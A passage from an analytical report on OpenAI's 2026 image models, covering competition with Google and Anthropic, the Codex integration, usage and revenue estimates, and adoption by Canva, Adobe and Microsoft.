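| February 2026 | | Nano Banana 2 |
| April 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.0 | |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | |
| October 2026 | | Nano Banana 2.1 |
| November 2026 | Images 2.6 | |

A release that follows another in the table isn't necessarily a reply to it. Neowin presents Images 2.0 as OpenAI's answer to Nano Banana 2, but if OpenAI was testing early versions in December, it had started work at least two months before Nano Banana 2 came out. Google's release could still have influenced when OpenAI launched Images 2.0 or which features it finished first.

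OpenAI seems to have been catching up with Google in adding web search to image generation. The AI Daily Brief's *What GPT Images 2 Unlocks* (2026), a podcast episode from the day after the launch, says Nano Banana 2 had already introduced Thinking mode's ability to search and check its work, though the host thought OpenAI had taken it further.

After the April launch, OpenAI had a record lead on Arena, and Google took about six months to release the next main version of Nano Banana. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT Image 2 with Images 2.5. Google's cheaper recent models suggest it is competing on price as well as quality.

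Google is also no longer the only close rival, since a Microsoft model had passed all of Google's on Arena by August.

### Competing with Anthropic for professionals

At the end of March, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million subscribers. Its revenue was $2 billion a month. More than 40% of that came from businesses, and OpenAI expected their share to reach half by the end of the year. An image tool that companies use every day could bring in far more money than another viral picture style, which could attract millions of people who never pay.

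Anthropic was the main threat to OpenAI in the market for workplace tools. Its coding tools had won over developers first, and Axios wrote in March that Anthropic's tools for other office work were winning over everyone else. Shortly before OpenAI announced the Sora closure, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told staff to stop being distracted by "side quests". According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*, she said OpenAI had to "nail" productivity, "particularly productivity on the business front".

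Anthropic moved into visual work on 17 April, four days before Images 2.0, with the release of Claude Design. The tool makes designs, prototypes, slides and one-page documents from a conversation, and was released as a research preview for paying customers only, including those on Team and Enterprise plans. It began as a tool for product mock-ups. In Anthropic's *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it*, the designer recalls a staff meeting where everyone used it to make slides, often just before their turn to present. That persuaded Anthropic to give the project a team, and its uses grew to include web pages, emails and animations.

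Claude Design and Images 2.0 can both produce a slide, but according to Marketing Edge, Claude Design produces working web pages and PowerPoint files, while Images 2.0 produces a flat picture. If a price on a sales team's slide rises from $40 to $45, someone can type the new number into a PowerPoint file with editable text. With a picture, they have to ask the model for an edit and then check that nothing else has changed. Images 2.0 makes more sense for a slide that needs a painted harbour or a realistic product photo.

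The two products therefore overlap less than their advertising suggests. Images 2.0 can't have been a response to Claude Design, because four days isn't long enough to develop an image model. But the companies wanted the same customers, including marketers and managers who need visual material but aren't designers.

This explains much of how OpenAI presented the release. Bloomberg Law describes the promised charts and scientific diagrams as part of an effort to appeal to professionals. Brockman's launch-day post mentions slides, marketing materials and diagrams for software documentation. SiliconANGLE describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's engineers asked the model to look through the company's online shop and make an advert for the items in stock. A small business might pay for such an advert, but few people would pay for another cartoon portrait.

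### Why OpenAI put image generation in Codex

Codex was OpenAI's main answer to Anthropic's coding tools. At the end of March it had more than 2 million weekly users, five times as many as three months earlier. OpenAI wanted people who don't write software to use it too, and planned to combine it with ChatGPT and a web browser in a "superapp".

On launch day, OpenAI also introduced Codex Labs, which offers companies workshops and help connecting Codex to their existing software. Two days later, OpenAI (2026) told developers they could now make visuals in the same place as their "apps, decks, mockups, and other artifacts".

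Image generation may also help OpenAI with a weakness in coding. In the interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman said that OpenAI had caught up with its rivals in coding but still had work to do on "front end", the part of a program that users see. With GPT Image 2 in Codex, a developer can ask for several pictures of a settings screen, choose one and have Codex write code that matches it. This is a good use for the model, though OpenAI hasn't said that it added the model for this reason. A misspelled button label in the picture hardly matters, because the developer can correct it in the code.

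The AI Daily Brief made a similar argument on 22 April, predicting that the model would matter more as part of larger systems than for viral pictures. The episode quotes enthusiastic early users, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many Codex users make images or whether the feature has attracted any customers.

### Usage after the launch

*Inside Image Generation's Renaissance Moment* (zhbchao, 2026) summarises a podcast in which OpenAI's image team said that ChatGPT was producing more than 1.5 billion images a week and that usage had grown by more than 50% since the launch. If both figures refer to the number of images, ChatGPT was producing about 1 billion a week before the launch.

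OpenAI's September figure of more than 3 billion images a week includes the API, while the earlier figure covers only ChatGPT, so the difference doesn't mean that use doubled over the summer. The September figure is still a useful measure of how much people used OpenAI's image tools while GPT Image 2 was the newest model, because OpenAI published it on the day Images 2.5 came out. Some of those images came from older models in the API. OpenAI's November figure of 4 billion a week is much less useful for judging GPT Image 2, because ChatGPT had switched to its successors.

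The new image model probably caused part of the growth, since it is the obvious explanation for an increase of more than 50% within about five weeks. But ChatGPT's total number of users may also have been growing, and people often try a new feature a few times and then stop. Separating these effects would require figures for images per user before and after the launch, which OpenAI hasn't published.

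### Why image counts say little about revenue

Only API customers pay for each image, and OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 3 billion they made.

Even if all 3 billion had been square pictures at GPT Image 2's API prices, the total could be almost anything:

Low quality: 3 billion × $0.006 = $18 million a week

High quality: 3 billion × $0.211 = $633 million a week

The second figure is more than OpenAI's revenue in March, about $460 million a week. OpenAI can't have been earning anything like that from images, so most of them were free or cheap.

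Free images can still bring in money indirectly. Some users may subscribe to get Thinking mode, and OpenAI was testing adverts in the free version of ChatGPT. In March those adverts were earning at a rate of just over $100 million a year, less than half a percent of the company's revenue. But OpenAI has to pay for the computing power used to make every free image. Such costs can be a serious problem even for a popular product. Sora was hugely popular at first but closed within seven months.

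OpenAI doesn't seem to have published subscriber or download figures for the weeks around the April launch, and they would be hard to interpret anyway, because new subscribers that spring could have come for images, for Codex or for a new language model. In late March, Altman told staff to expect a "very strong model" within weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Before Images 2.0 existed, OpenAI already expected business revenue to catch up with consumer revenue, so reaching that target wouldn't show that the image model had helped.

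### Canva, Adobe and Microsoft

Adoption by other companies is somewhat better evidence of commercial value, because these companies pay for what they use and can choose a rival's model. Canva announced on launch day that it would add GPT Image 2. Adobe had added one of the Images 2.5 models to Firefly, its AI image service, by the time OpenAI announced them in September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio*.

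Adobe's decision is better evidence about OpenAI's image models in general than about GPT Image 2, which customers may never have used in Adobe's products. Neither announcement includes how many pictures customers make with OpenAI's models or what the partners pay for them, so the models' availability doesn't show how much OpenAI sells through these partners.

Microsoft, by contrast, has moved Bing Image Creator to its own image model, even though it is a long-standing OpenAI partner and invested in the company again in March. It may have switched to avoid paying a supplier and to decide for itself when to retire a model, not necessarily because it thought GPT Image 2 was worse. Still, the move shows that OpenAI can't count on its closest partners as customers, however well its models rank.
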